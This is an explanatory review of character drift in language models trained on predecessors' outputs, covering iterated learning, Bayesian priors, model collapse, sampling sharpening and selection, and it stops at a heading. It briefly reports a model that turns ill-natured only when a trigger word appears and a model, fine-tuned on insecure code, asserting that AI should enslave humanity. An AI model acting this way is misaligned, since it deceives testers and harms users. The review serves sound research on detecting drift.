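# Character drift in language models trained on their predecessors' outputs

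## The training loop and what counts as a model's character

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to each word or piece of a word (a token) that might come next in a text. Developers first train it on a very large body of text, then fine-tune it by continuing the training on a much smaller set of examples that show how an assistant should reply. Other language models, sometimes including the model's direct predecessor, now write many of these examples. The predecessor's examples contain its tone, verbal habits and leanings as well as useful content. Over a chain of models, these traits may grow stronger, hold steady or fade. Character drift is an unintended change in these traits.

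### How the loop works

One round of the loop is called a generation. A developer gives the current model a set of prompts and samples its replies. The developer then keeps either all the replies or only those that some judge rates highly, and fine-tunes a successor on them. The successor replaces the current model, and the round starts again. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, call such a chain of models a lineage, and ran theirs for ten generations.

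Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) study a simplified version of the loop in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*. They fine-tuned an open model on a small seed set of replies that strongly displayed one trait, such as superstitious optimism. They then asked the seeded model about everyday dilemmas involving work, health and life decisions, trained the next model on its answers, and repeated the process, in some runs for 20 rounds. They added the trait only through the seed set, so whatever remained of it in the tenth model came from the models before it.

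*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) says that commercial pipelines increasingly route a model's filtered replies back into its own training. An older model may also write the candidate replies that people rank, or do the ranking itself. A loop can form unintentionally, because the web pages that developers collect for the next model already contain text from the last one.

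### Three ways of training on model-written text

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate example replies to prompts. It adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) so that each token of an example reply becomes more probable given the tokens before it. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on this stage of training, credits SFT with teaching format and the basic ability to follow instructions. SFT has no way to mark part of an example as unwanted, so if one reply in ten opens by praising the user's question, the model is trained to imitate the praise along with everything else.

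Direct preference optimization (DPO) works on comparisons. Each example holds one prompt and two replies, and a person or a model has marked one of the two as better. As Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set it up, the training makes the chosen reply more probable and the rejected reply less so, and measures both changes against a frozen copy, the reference model. For one pair the quantity to minimise is

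−log σ( β · [ log( p(chosen) / r(chosen) ) − log( p(rejected) / r(rejected) ) ] )

where p is a reply's probability under the model in training, r its probability under the reference model, σ a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β a setting that controls how closely the model must stay to the reference. No term in the formula stands for the right amount of anything. If the chosen reply is always the more flattering of the two, the loss keeps falling as the gap between them widens, more and more slowly, and never turns back. SFT gives the successor something to match, whereas DPO gives it a direction in which to move.

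Self-distillation uses one model in two roles. The "teacher" receives the prompt plus some extra context, such as an instruction, a worked example or feedback. The "student", the same model without that context, is trained to match the teacher's token probabilities. A model can teach itself this way because it performs better with the extra context. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) report that, on a test of choosing the right software tool, their model solved 42% of the problems unaided and all of them when given a demonstration. The same method can also teach a manner of replying. A developer writes "be warm and brief" above each prompt, then trains the model to reply that way without the instruction. Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026), in *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, study the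 recursive form, in which the updated student becomes the teacher for the next round. *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) also uses the term "self-distillation" when the teacher is an earlier version of the model, and most of the loops described above would qualify in that wider sense.

### Choices that shape the outcome

With a restart, the developer trains each generation from a fresh copy of the same base model (the model as it stood before the loop began), so a trait can reach the successor only through the training text. With carry-over, the developer continues from the predecessor's weights, so the successor shows the trait even before training on any new examples. Roe and colleagues restarted their SFT runs and mostly used carry-over for DPO. A "generation five" model has therefore had one round of fine-tuning, on the fifth batch of text, if it was restarted, but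 five successive rounds if its weights were carried over.

Filtering is one form of selection, which is any step that makes some outputs more likely than others to enter the training set. Selection can be based on a judge model, a reward score or users' thumbs-up clicks. SFT can use every reply the predecessor produced, without selection, but DPO needs some way to decide which reply counts as chosen. Roe and colleagues always chose the newer model's reply over the original model's, to simulate users who consistently prefer the latest version.

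The training set may also include text other than the predecessor's latest replies. *A Dominant Supplier Slows Recursive Drift More Than It Steers It* (2026) reviews the main options: replacing the old data at each generation, accumulating it so that early text stays in the pool, or mixing in text written by people. Researchers have studied these options mainly as remedies for model collapse, in which models trained repeatedly on model output lose rare content and then quality. The options matter for character because human text, or text from before the loop, pulls the successor back towards habits that the predecessor did not have.

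Finally, the amount of data matters. Roe and colleagues passed down as few as 30 replies per generation in some runs and as many as 1,000 in others. If a verbal habit appears in 2% of replies, more than half of random batches of 30 will not include it, and the successor in a restart design then has nothing to copy. A random batch of 1,000 will almost certainly include it.

### Defining a trait by behaviour

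A trait is a measurable tendency of a model's replies across many prompts. In *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits*, Ward, Yang and colleagues (2024) formally define a trait measure as a function that takes a set of prompt–reply pairs and returns a score. On this account, a character is a list of such scores. In one experiment, they asked a model 100 yes-or-no questions, recorded the percentage of answers that expressed hostility to gay and transgender people, and repeated the sampling 100 times. The average measures the strength of the trait. The spread shows how consistently the model displays it, so that a chance run of random answers isn't mistaken for a trait.

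The definition does not depend on whether a model feels or believes anything. A flattery rate of 30%, for example, describes the model's replies. Asking the model to describe itself would be a poor substitute for measuring those replies because, as Kaplan points out, the self-description comes from the same weights whose change is in question. Researchers usually put a fixed set of questions to each generation and have a separate model grade the answers. Roe and colleagues used 12 questions per trait, and their judge model gave each answer two scores from 1 to 100, one for the trait and one for coherence.

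Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, reserve "character" for a lasting disposition inside the model and call its outward expression "persona". They support the distinction with a model trained on 500 ill-natured replies to prompts with a trigger word and 500 decent replies to prompts without one. It then behaved badly when the trigger appeared and close to normally otherwise. A behavioural definition can accommodate this by giving the model separate scores for prompts with and without the trigger, but a tester who never uses the trigger learns only the second score. Every trait score therefore depends on the prompts as well as the model. Su and colleagues also rely on behaviour to measure the strength of a trait, which a judge scores from 0 to 100.

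### Wording, manner and attitudes

Some kinds of drift are easier for a reader to spot than others. Changes in wording are the simplest, since a program can measure how often a model uses a favourite word ("goblin" is a real case from released models) or what share of the characters in a reply are emojis.

Manner covers warmth, length, formality and flattery. Lambert illustrates it with two replies to someone panicking about a presentation. One tells the person to practise, sleep and stop overthinking. The other acknowledges the stress, then suggests a single practice run. The advice is nearly the same and a test of correctness would not separate the replies, but a user would notice the difference at once. According to Lambert, preference training such as DPO mainly affects manner.

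A model's attitudes show in what its replies recommend, predict or decline to do. They include pessimism, a low opinion of humanity, and readiness to refuse a dangerous request or to accept being switched off. Ordinary tests of ability can completely miss a change in these attitudes. When Su and colleagues fine-tuned two models on malicious replies, the models' scores on a standard knowledge exam barely changed.

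A single trait can affect a model's vocabulary, manner, and outlook. The "bliss" trait in the experiments of Roe and colleagues combines a vocabulary of spirals and flames with an effusive manner and a mystical outlook. A model with this trait told a user who felt invisible, "You are seen—the Spiral sees all." A word count would detect this trait early, but it would not help detect that a model had grown gloomier if the model still wrote in ordinary prose.

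### Amplification, maintenance and decay

Suppose that 10% of a model's replies open with a compliment on the question. If that share grows by a quarter in each generation, it passes 30% in the fifth, which is amplification. If it varies without a trend, as in 11%, 9%, 10%, 10%, that is maintenance. If it halves in each generation, it falls to about 0.3% by the fifth, which is decay.

Judges are noisy, so researchers need a rule for what counts as a real rise. Roe and colleagues count a rise as amplification only if some generation from the fourth onwards scores at least 15 points out of 100 above the seeded model. If percentages are treated as points, the growing compliment habit would not qualify at generation four, when it is 14.4 points above its start, but would at generation five, when it is 20.5 points above. Whether a study finds amplification therefore depends partly on how many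 generations it runs.

### Changes of other kinds

Much of the literature uses "drift" to mean a change within a single conversation. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) defines persona drift as a gradual departure from the personality that the provider specified, and cites an experiment in which Llama 2 70B shifted significantly within eight rounds of talking to itself. In the 100-turn conversations of *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (2026), models instructed to be cold grew warmer and models instructed to be sarcastic grew milder, each moving back towards its default manner. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) reports that models drifted most in conversations about therapy and philosophy and only slightly in coding. But *ContextEcho* (2026) found substantial drift in some of the 23 models it tested on long programming sessions. That test placed the models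 in a session transcript from elsewhere, so it doesn't show how far each would have drifted in a session of its own.

In all these cases the weights do not change, and the model returns to its earlier manner in a new conversation. Drift over generations is in the weights, so it is present from the first message of every conversation. Drift within conversations can contribute to drift over generations if a developer trains a model on replies sampled from late in long conversations.

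Developers also change a model's character on purpose. They rewrite their guidelines, or decide that users want shorter answers, and train accordingly. The resulting change in scores may look exactly like drift, so telling the two apart requires a record of what the developer intended. Unintended side effects of deliberate training count as drift. Kaplan cites the finding that a model fine-tuned to write insecure code later answered unrelated questions by asserting that AI should enslave humanity.

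### The 2023 agenda

Researchers were worried about such chains before most of the measurements were made. In 2023 Quintin Pope, with Owen Dudney and Roman Engeler, set out a research agenda called "supervising AIs improving AIs". They expected researchers to use the best available model to prepare the next one's training data, so that each AI would shape its successor. They thought this was riskier than letting AI improve model architectures, chiefly because a model's behaviour comes mostly from its data.

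Their main example was a filter. Suppose a model with a slight bias against some group has to remove "factually implausible" texts from a training set. It removes a few too many favourable texts about that group, the next model learns a stronger bias from what is left, and that model removes more. They argued that style could drift in the same way if a model asked to improve a text keeps falling back on the few styles it rates as good writing, and they suspected that ChatGPT's habit of producing only one kind of poem was an instance. The agenda offered mechanisms and a programme of work, but reported no observed case of a trait growing from one model to the next.

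Pope and his co-authors saw most clearly how hard it is to notice changes between models. Developers compared models on fixed sets of test prompts, each built for one known concern such as toxic language, so they would miss a change that nobody had thought to test for. Pope and his co-authors proposed sampling many conversations from the old and new models, using a program to group the texts by content, and looking for groups that came mostly from one model. If 90% of a group labelled "positive statements about geese" came from the new model, training might have made it more positive about geese. They also saw that this could mislead, because if 90% of a group of negative statements about geese came from the new model too, it might only be mentioning geese more often.

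## What theory predicts when each model only copies the last

The mechanisms in the 2023 agenda depended on a model that filtered or rewrote text. But traits can also change when each model only learns to reproduce a batch of its predecessor's replies, with nobody selecting or rewriting them. The mathematics for predicting how traits change comes from research on human languages, which children learn from adults who learned them the same way.

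### The pull towards the prior

Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, analysed a chain of idealised learners. Each learner receives some utterances from the previous one, settles on a hypothesis about the language behind them, and produces new utterances for the next. Before any utterances arrive, the learner already gives each hypothesis a probability. These probabilities are its prior. The learner combines them with the evidence by Bayes' rule:

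P(h | d) = P(d | h) · P(h) / P(d)

Here P(h) is the prior probability of hypothesis h, P(d | h) is the probability of the data d if h is true, and P(h | d) is the posterior, the probability of h given the data. For Griffiths and Kalish, the prior covers everything that makes one hypothesis easier to acquire than another, and they don't assume it is innate knowledge. A learner needs a lot of evidence to adopt a hypothesis with a low prior. In a chain of language models with restarts, the base model's weights and the training method together act as the prior.

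Their main result concerns learners that pick a hypothesis at random, in proportion to its posterior probability. Along a chain of such learners, the probability that a learner picks a given hypothesis approaches that hypothesis's prior probability, whatever the first learner saw. This happens because the prior acts at every step, while the first learner's data enter only once. The only condition is that the chain can eventually get from any hypothesis to any other.

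The same argument works for a trait. Let the trait be a verbal habit, and let the prior be a Beta(2,8) distribution over how often the habit occurs. This prior has a mean of 0.2 and carries the weight of ten earlier replies, two with the habit and eight without. The predecessor shows the habit in 60% of its replies and passes on 40 of them. On average 24 contain it, so the successor's estimate is (2 + 24) / (10 + 40) = 0.52. In general,

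new rate = (2 + 40 × old rate) / 50

and the gap between the trait and 0.2 shrinks to 40/50 of its size in each generation. With 990 examples it shrinks to only 990/1000.

| Starting rate and examples per generation | After 1 generation | After 5 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60, 40 examples | 0.52 | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| 0.60, 990 examples | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| 0.05, 40 examples | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.18 |

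In the last row, the habit starts below the prior's mean, so its rate more than triples in ten generations even though nothing in the loop favours it. These figures are averages over many chains. If the learners draw at random from the posterior, the long-run rates of single chains spread around 0.2 with a standard deviation of about 0.12.

Half of the original gap is gone after about three generations with 40 examples, and after about 69 generations with 990. A ten-generation experiment with large batches could therefore make a decaying trait look stable. Nobody knows how many examples a real base model's prior is equivalent to, and the number must depend on the learning rate and how often training repeats each example. The theory therefore predicts the shape of the curve much better than how fast the trait decays.

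Giving each generation more data than the last can stop the decay. In *Self-Sustaining Iterated Learning*, Chazelle and Wang (2016) proved that if the learners choose among a finite number of hypotheses, a batch size that grows with the logarithm of the generation number preserves the original hypothesis indefinitely, with a probability as close to 1 as desired. The batch size then grows by the same amount from generation 10 to 100 as from generation 1 to 10. For a Gaussian model, in which the quantity to be learned can take any value, they found that batches growing roughly in proportion to the generation number are enough.

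### Learners that pick the likeliest hypothesis

A learner may instead always adopt the hypothesis with the highest posterior probability. Griffiths and Kalish compare the two kinds of learner in a world with two languages. Each learner is presented with one object and either hears the language's single word or doesn't. Suppose the languages agree on half of all objects, speakers err 5% of the time, and the prior gives the first language a probability of 0.6.

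If learners draw a language at random in proportion to its probability, the first language settles at 60%. If they pick the most likely language, the formula gives about 95%. This is because half of the observations can't distinguish the languages, and in those cases the learners always choose the one the prior favours. The result would be the same with a prior of 0.51 or 0.9, so even a slight preference in the prior makes the first language nearly universal.

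Griffiths and Kalish note that gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment of weights that trains neural networks, can count as a way of choosing the most likely hypothesis. If that holds for language models, a preference could become much stronger over a chain of models than it was in the base model.

People in such chains behave roughly as the theory predicts. Kalish and colleagues (2007), in *Iterated Learning*, had each participant learn a relation between two quantities from the previous participant's answers, and the chains converged on the learners' biases. Chazelle and Wang describe such an experiment, in which the first person saw 20 points scattered around a falling line and redrew them from memory for the next person. After nine rounds, the points followed a rising line.

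### No steady push when the weights carry over

In a carry-over chain, SFT starts from the very model that wrote the training text. Each reply pushes the weights along the gradient of its log-probability (the direction that raises it fastest), and for a single reply this push can be large. But averaged over everything the model might write, with each reply x weighted by its probability p(x), it comes to

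Σ p(x) · ∇ log p(x) = Σ ∇ p(x) = ∇ Σ p(x) = ∇ 1 = 0

The first step holds because the gradient of log p is the gradient of p divided by p, and the last step holds because probabilities always add up to 1.

If a habit appears in one reply out of ten, each reply with it pushes the habit's probability up with a force of 1/0.1 = 10, and each reply without it pushes the probability down with a force of 1/0.9, or about 1.11. Ten typical replies include one with the habit and nine without, so the upward and downward pushes cancel.

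*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar but looser point, that text generated by models will usually produce very small gradients, so one might expect only moderate change from training on it. The exact identity holds only for samples from the model's full, unaltered distribution, with no filter and no instruction that the developer later removes from the prompt. It also covers only the first small step of training. After that step, the model differs slightly from the one that generated the text, and further training on the text pushes it, on average, back towards that earlier model.

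When each generation restarts from the base model, the average gradient points towards the predecessor's habits. If training stops before the model fully adopts them, the remaining gap is the pull towards the prior. With carry-over, each model starts from its predecessor instead, so there is no fixed starting point to pull it back. On average, a trait planted in the first generation then has no tendency to fade, nor do the base model's leanings tend to grow.

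### The random walk that remains

Chance still changes how often a trait appears. In the simplest theoretical model, each generation writes n replies, a share p of them show the trait, and the successor shows it at exactly that rate. The expected change in p is zero, but p typically moves by about √(p(1−p)/n) each generation.

If a habit starts in 10% of replies and each model trains on a batch of 1,000, the standard deviation of the habit's share across chains of models is about one percentage point after one generation and three points after ten. With batches of 30, it is 5.5 points after one generation and 16 after ten. Because a share can't fall below zero, a spread of 16 points means that the habit has become rare or extinct in most chains and common in a few. At this batch size, the habit has a 4% chance of vanishing in the first batch.

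The chain also loses variety. If a share p of replies have the habit, the chance that two randomly chosen replies differ in it is 2p(1−p). Its expected value is multiplied by 1 − 1/n each generation, where n is the batch size, so it halves in about 20 generations with batches of 30 and in about 690 with batches of 1,000. Eventually either every reply has the habit or none does, and each later model has only that kind of reply to copy.

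Because the average stays the same, a habit that starts at 10% takes over completely in one chain out of ten and disappears in the other nine. Shumailov and colleagues derive the general result that a distribution over any number of outcomes ends up on a single outcome, with a probability equal to that outcome's original share. Chazelle and Wang compare the loss of a language along a chain of learners to genetic drift, in which a gene variant can spread through a whole population by luck. A developer who sees a trait take over in one lineage therefore can't conclude that something favoured it, and would need several chains from the same start to tell.

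Shumailov and colleagues also analyze traits that vary along a scale. Suppose that warmth scores follow a bell curve, and that each generation estimates the curve's mean and variance from a fixed number of samples. They prove that the variance goes to zero with probability 1, while the expected distance from the original curve grows without limit. With 100 samples per generation, the mean has typically moved by one original standard deviation after 100 generations. The replies become more uniform in warmth, around a value that has shifted through sampling error.

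### Sharpening by sampling settings

The zero-gradient identity fails whenever the sampling settings alter the model's probabilities. The most common such setting is temperature. Sampling at temperature τ raises every probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to 1. A temperature below 1 makes likely options even more likely, at the expense of unlikely ones.

If a model uses one of two phrases 60% of the time and the other 40%, the odds are 1.5 to 1. Sampling at a temperature of 0.8 raises these odds to the power 1.25, which makes them 1.66 to 1, so the more common phrase appears in 62% of replies. A successor that copies these replies perfectly has a 62/38 split at a temperature of 1, and sampling from it at 0.8 sharpens the split again. After five generations the split is about 78/22, and after ten it is about 98/2. At a temperature of 0.3, it reaches about 99/1 in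 two generations.

A minority habit that starts at 10%, against a single alternative, likewise falls to about 0.1% in five generations at a temperature of 0.8. Top-p sampling can remove rare options even faster. With a setting of 0.95, the program keeps the most likely tokens until their combined probability reaches 95% and discards the rest, so an option at 3% may be gone after one generation. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, a survey by Xie and Hu (2026), lists low temperature and tight top-p limits among the causes of lost rare content.

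A restart works against sharpening when the prior favours the less common option. If the earlier example (prior mean 0.2, starting rate 0.6, 40 examples) also uses the temperature of 0.8, sampling raises the habit's rate from 0.60 to 0.62, and the prior then lowers it to 0.54. After another generation the rate is 0.48. The habit is now the minority option, so sharpening lowers its rate too.

The arithmetic is easy in the two-phrase case because the whole trait is one choice. Gloom or warmth depends on many small word choices, and sharpening each of them makes a reply more typical of the model, but not necessarily gloomier or warmer. For most planted traits, a more typical reply is less like the seed examples.

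### Model collapse

A study by Shumailov and colleagues made these effects widely known and named them model collapse. Models first lose rare content, and in the late stage their output has little variety and hardly resembles the original data. The study attributes the damage to three sources of error. Finite samples miss rare events, a model may be unable to represent the true distribution, and training may fail to find the best fit even when the model could represent that distribution.

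The researchers tested this on OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, which they fine-tuned on Wikipedia articles. The fine-tuned model read each 64-token block of the training set and predicted the next 64 tokens, and these predictions became the next model's training text. The researchers measured perplexity on real articles, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Fine-tuning on real text had lowered it from 115 to 34. Over later generations trained with no original text, perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points. When each generation's training data included a random 10% of the original text, it rose only slightly.

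More of the later models' output was text to which the first model assigned high probability, but the output also contained a growing number of sequences that the first model would never have produced. The researchers generated the text with beam search, which looks for highly probable continuations instead of sampling at random, so their chain involved strong sharpening as well as copying.

In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) objected that each generation in such experiments discards the previous generation's data, whereas text on the web accumulates. They trained small language models from scratch on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories, and had each model write a set of the same size. The next model trained on either the new stories alone or the new and old stories together. When new stories replaced old ones, error on held-out stories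 rose with each generation, and faster at a temperature of 0.3 than at 1.0. When the stories accumulated, error stayed level or fell.

Accumulating data prevented the decline because it kept the original batch, not because it made the training set larger. When the replacement arm's training set grew to the same size with purely synthetic stories, its models still got worse, only more slowly. The original batch didn't have to be human writing, since GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written TinyStories. For character, this means that an accumulated pool keeps a lineage near the first batch's traits, good or bad.

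Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved a matching result for chains of linear regressions, in which each model fits a straight-line relation to the last one's noisy output. The squared error grows in proportion to the number of generations with replacement, but stays below a fixed limit with accumulation. When data accumulate, the batch from generation i makes up only one part in i of the pool, so the errors add up like 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ..., a sum that never exceeds 1.65. The same calculation applies to the random walk above. With 30 replies per generation, replacement left a 10% habit with a spread of 16 points after ten generations. If the replies instead accumulate on top of an original batch of 30, the spread stays below about 4.4 points however many generations follow.

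The image models, called variational autoencoders, were exceptions. Their error kept rising slowly even with accumulation, and the faces they generated lost details such as glasses. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) adds that training on a pool full of synthetic data can produce a worse final model than training on the real data alone.

Accumulation also does less against a systematic push than against noise. At a temperature of 0.8, the 60/40 choice reached 98/2 after ten generations of replacement. If each batch joins the pool instead, the choice reaches about 66/34 after ten generations, but it keeps drifting because the steps shrink like 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, and their sum grows without limit. A steady supply of fresh real data, which *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) reviews as the main alternative, limits the drift better because its share of the training set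 does not shrink.

An experiment on political bias fits this distinction. Holistic AI's *Bias Amplification* describes a chain of models built from GPT-2 (a small OpenAI model from 2019) and trained on US political news. The models leaned further right with each cycle. Accumulating the data didn't stop this, even when it controlled collapse, and the company's researchers traced collapse and bias to different groups of neurons. GPT-2 is very different from a current assistant, but the result suggests that preventing collapse may not prevent drift.

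### The theorem that bias grows

*Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution* (Ren, Guo and colleagues, 2024) applies the analysis of Bayesian chains to language models. In each generation, a model learns from its predecessor's examples, goes through an optional "interaction" phase that rules out hypotheses that fail at some task, and then writes examples for its successor. A hypothesis may be an explicit rule or something as loose as a preference for concise answers.

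According to their theorem, after enough generations the models put all their probability on one hypothesis, which is a peak of the prior among the hypotheses that the interaction phase allows. Without that phase, only the prior determines which hypotheses are peaks. The peak may be local, so the starting point can still influence which one the chain reaches.

The proof requires every generation to have the same prior and each model to write its examples from the most likely hypothesis. The second condition turns a slight lean into certainty, as in the two-language case. To connect the theorem with language models, Ren and colleagues argue that a model that reads examples in its prompt behaves as if it first picked the most likely hypothesis and then wrote from it. Their argument for training that changes the weights is weaker. They argue that such training makes the predecessor's examples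 more probable, and so implicitly favours hypotheses that would have produced them.

Their first experiment used a puzzle in which some of five objects switch on a light. Each object can be on, off or undetermined, which makes 243 possible rules. A model read a few examples and stated a rule, the next examples came from that rule, and the cycle repeated. The model's uncertainty over the 243 rules fell almost to zero, faster at lower temperatures. The researchers then introduced a bias by renaming one object "screen" and telling the model to turn off the screen after the experiment. When the examples gave only weak evidence about the rule, the chain converged fully on "off" for the screen under five of six versions of the prompt. The bias had less effect when the evidence was strong. In chains without checks, the final rules explained an average of only 4.8 to 6.4 of the eight original examples,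 depending on the model.

In a second task, which had no stated rule, models invented acronyms and the words they stood for, and each batch of 20 served as the examples for the next. Language models tend to prefer common words. The share of acronyms that were common words rose from 20% to about 94% in chains that began with four of them, and from 10% to 44% in chains that began with two.

Only the last experiment by Ren and colleagues changed any weights. They trained Llama 2 7B with repeated rounds of DPO on its own replies, and its average reply grew much longer than that of a model after ordinary SFT. In a poster on the same work, they say that weight updates such as DPO amplify the prior's bias more than prompting does. But another model ranked the replies in each round, so the growth may reflect that model's preferences as much as the prior, and this kind of selection has its own dynamics.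 The prompt experiments are therefore cleaner evidence about pure copying.

### Why bias can grow while traits fade

The equation behind the theorem also predicts that traits can decay along a chain, as they did in the fine-tuning runs of Vo and colleagues. With a prior mean of 0.2, a habit that starts at 0.05 grows and one that starts at 0.60 fades. "Bias" in the theorem means the learner's own leaning, whereas the traits in most fine-tuning experiments are foreign to the base model because a researcher planted them with unusual seed examples.

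The direction in which a trait drifts in a restart chain should be predictable from how often the base model shows it unprompted, measured before the chain begins and after light fine-tuning on neutral examples. Superstitious optimism seeded in the first batch should fade if that rate is near zero. If the base model tends to give long answers, later models should return to them even if the first batch is terse. A trait the base model already favors grows only to its strength in the prior if each model samples a hypothesis from its posterior. It can grow well beyond that if each model picks the most likely hypothesis, or if the developer samples outputs at a low temperature.

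### Chains of prompts without training

Testing the theory takes little compute with models whose weights never change. Each step builds a new prompt from the last answer, so the prior is the same at every step, as it is in a restart chain. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, ran 100 such chains of 12 steps with GPT-4 for each of several questions. In one, GPT-4 read a man's age and predicted his total lifespan, and a program then drew a new age at random between 1 and that prediction for the next prompt.

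For a question about cause and effect, chains from four different starting points settled within seven or eight steps into a stable distribution that looked much like the one people produce. Zhu and Griffiths then used this distribution as a prior to predict separate judgements by GPT-4, with only modest success. For causes that produce an effect, its typical error was 0.19, against 0.21 for a prior that treats all strengths as equally likely. For causes that prevent an effect, its error was 0.27, against 0.26. In both cases, predictions from the recovered prior correlated better with GPT-4's judgements.

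Their coin-flip result is harder to interpret. GPT-4 saw ten flips and estimated the coin's bias, and a program generated the next ten flips from that estimate. The estimates drifted towards 0 or 1. Zhu and Griffiths interpreted this drift as reflecting GPT-4's prior, since people's estimates do the same. But the estimates would also drift to 0 or 1 if each one just matched the share of heads in the last ten flips. With ten flips per step, such a chain loses 72% of its variety in 12 steps, even with no preference for extremes.

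Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, passed human-written texts through chains of 50 steps. At each step, a model had to rephrase the text, take inspiration from it or continue it, and the researchers scored the result for toxicity, positivity, difficulty and length. They fitted a straight line to predict the final score from the original text's score. The steeper the line, the more the final score depends on the original. If the line is flat, all chains end at the same score, which the researchers call an attractor.

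Looser instructions produced stronger attractors than "rephrase" did, and attractors were stronger for toxicity than for length. This agrees with the Bayesian account, in which the prior matters most when the data constrain the answer least. It suggests that, in a training loop, open-ended replies such as advice or stories pull a successor towards the model's defaults more than closely specified replies do. Many of the final distributions differed significantly from those after a single step, so tests of single replies would have missed the change. Perez and colleagues avoid the word "prior" because they doubt that language models have priors in the sense that people do. They also found that fine-tuning can move an attractor or change its strength, which matters for any chain in which the model's weights change between generations.

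### Where the Bayesian account may fail

Zhu and Griffiths themselves describe neural networks as far from ideal Bayesian learners. A Bayesian learner counts each example once, but fine-tuning may go over the same batch several times, which gives chance features of the batch too much weight. It may also stop before the model has learned the batch's other features.

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) provide a direct comparison with gradient training in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*. They ran restart chains of ten generations with two 7-billion-parameter models. Each generation passed on 50,000 passages sampled at a temperature of 0.8. One of their measures was compositionality, the degree to which sentences with similar meanings also have similar grammar. Without filtering, compositionality rose to 0.47 by generation three and then fell to 0.31 by generation ten. In a second set of chains, which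 began with artificially regular text, it started at 0.52, reached 0.54 in generation three, and ended at 0.33.

The two endpoints are close together despite the different starting points, as convergence to a prior would predict. But the rise and fall does not fit the simple equation, in which the average gap to the prior shrinks at every step and never changes sign. A test that stopped at generation three would have shown amplification. Guo and colleagues expected this shape from work on human languages, where learning pressure alone first tidies a language and later impoverishes it. They call the link between the two fields a structural correspondence rather than a mathematical equivalence, and cite evidence that learners who don't follow Bayes' rule can show similar dynamics.

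The equation also follows one trait at a time, and giving each trait its own rate would still leave out the interactions between them. In a network, the same weights affect many traits, so examples that strengthen one habit can shift another that never appears in them. For example, training a model on insecure code changed what it wrote about humanity. A prior over complete characters could describe these interactions in principle, but nobody can write one down for a real model.

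Commercial developers sometimes replace the base model, which changes the prior partway through the chain. Ren and colleagues expect their analysis to partly hold if the different models learned from similar text. If the models learned from dissimilar text, a trait that was fading under the old base model may start to grow under the new one, even if the loop itself stays the same.

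## What selection adds to copying

When each model only copies the last, the base model's tendencies, the sampling settings and chance determine how a trait changes. Most developers also select which replies to train on. This selection can move a trait in a direction that nothing else in the loop favours, and it acts again in every generation.

### How a small advantage compounds

Suppose that a model writes reply x with probability p(x), and that a selector keeps such a reply with probability a(x). If the successor exactly reproduces what the selector kept, its probabilities are

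new p(x) = p(x) · a(x) / ā

where ā is the share of all replies that the selector keeps. A reply becomes more common if its chance of passing the selector is above average, and less common if it is below.

When a reply either has a habit or lacks it, each round of selection multiplies the habit's odds (the share of replies with it divided by the share without it) by the acceptance rate for replies with the habit divided by the rate for those without. If the filter keeps 30% of replies with the habit and 20% of those without, the odds grow by a factor of 1.5. Rates of 90% and 60% give the same factor, so a lenient filter can shift a habit as fast as a strict one. The table tracks a habit that starts in 0.1% of replies.

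| Ratio of acceptance rates | After 5 rounds | After 10 | After 20 | Rounds to reach half of replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.16% | 0.26% | 0.67% | about 72 |
| 1.5 | 0.75% | 5.5% | 77% | about 17 |
| 3 | 20% | 98% | over 99.9% | about 6 |

At a ratio of 1.5, the habit needs ten rounds to reach about 5% of replies and only seven more to reach half.

Chance still matters while the habit is rare. If each successor trains on 1,000 selected replies and shows the habit at exactly the rate found in those replies, the habit dies out in about 42% of chains despite its advantage and takes over in the other 58%. Without selection, it would take over in only one chain in a thousand.

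### Traits that vary by degree

Warmth and gloom come in degrees, so they have an average rather than odds. The Price equation, which George Price published in 1970 for evolving populations, gives the change in that average:

change in average z = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E[w · Δz] / w̄

Here z is a reply's score on the trait, and w is the number of times the reply enters the training set, with average w̄. The online essay *Fruit of Preterition* derives the equation in two lines, with no assumptions about biology, and calls the two terms selection and transmission. The selection term is positive if high-scoring replies enter the training set more often. In biology, Δz is the difference between parent and offspring. In a language model, no single reply is the parent of another, so in practice the transmission term is the gap between the average score of the selected replies and the average score of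 what the successor then writes. The pull towards the prior in a restart chain is part of this term.

The covariance is the correlation between w and z multiplied by their standard deviations. If a filter keeps half of the replies, the standard deviation of w equals its mean, so the selection term reduces to the correlation times the standard deviation of z. For example, if warmth scores have a standard deviation of 10 points and a correlation of 0.3 with passing the filter, selection raises average warmth by 3 points in one round. With a standard deviation of 2 points and the same correlation, the increase would be 0.6 points.

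Selection can make a trait more common even if nobody wants it. A judge that selects replies only for thoroughness will increase flattery if the more thorough replies also happen to be more flattering. The judge's instructions would not reveal this, so a developer would have to score both the kept and the discarded replies for flattery and compare them.

### Forecasting drift from the first round

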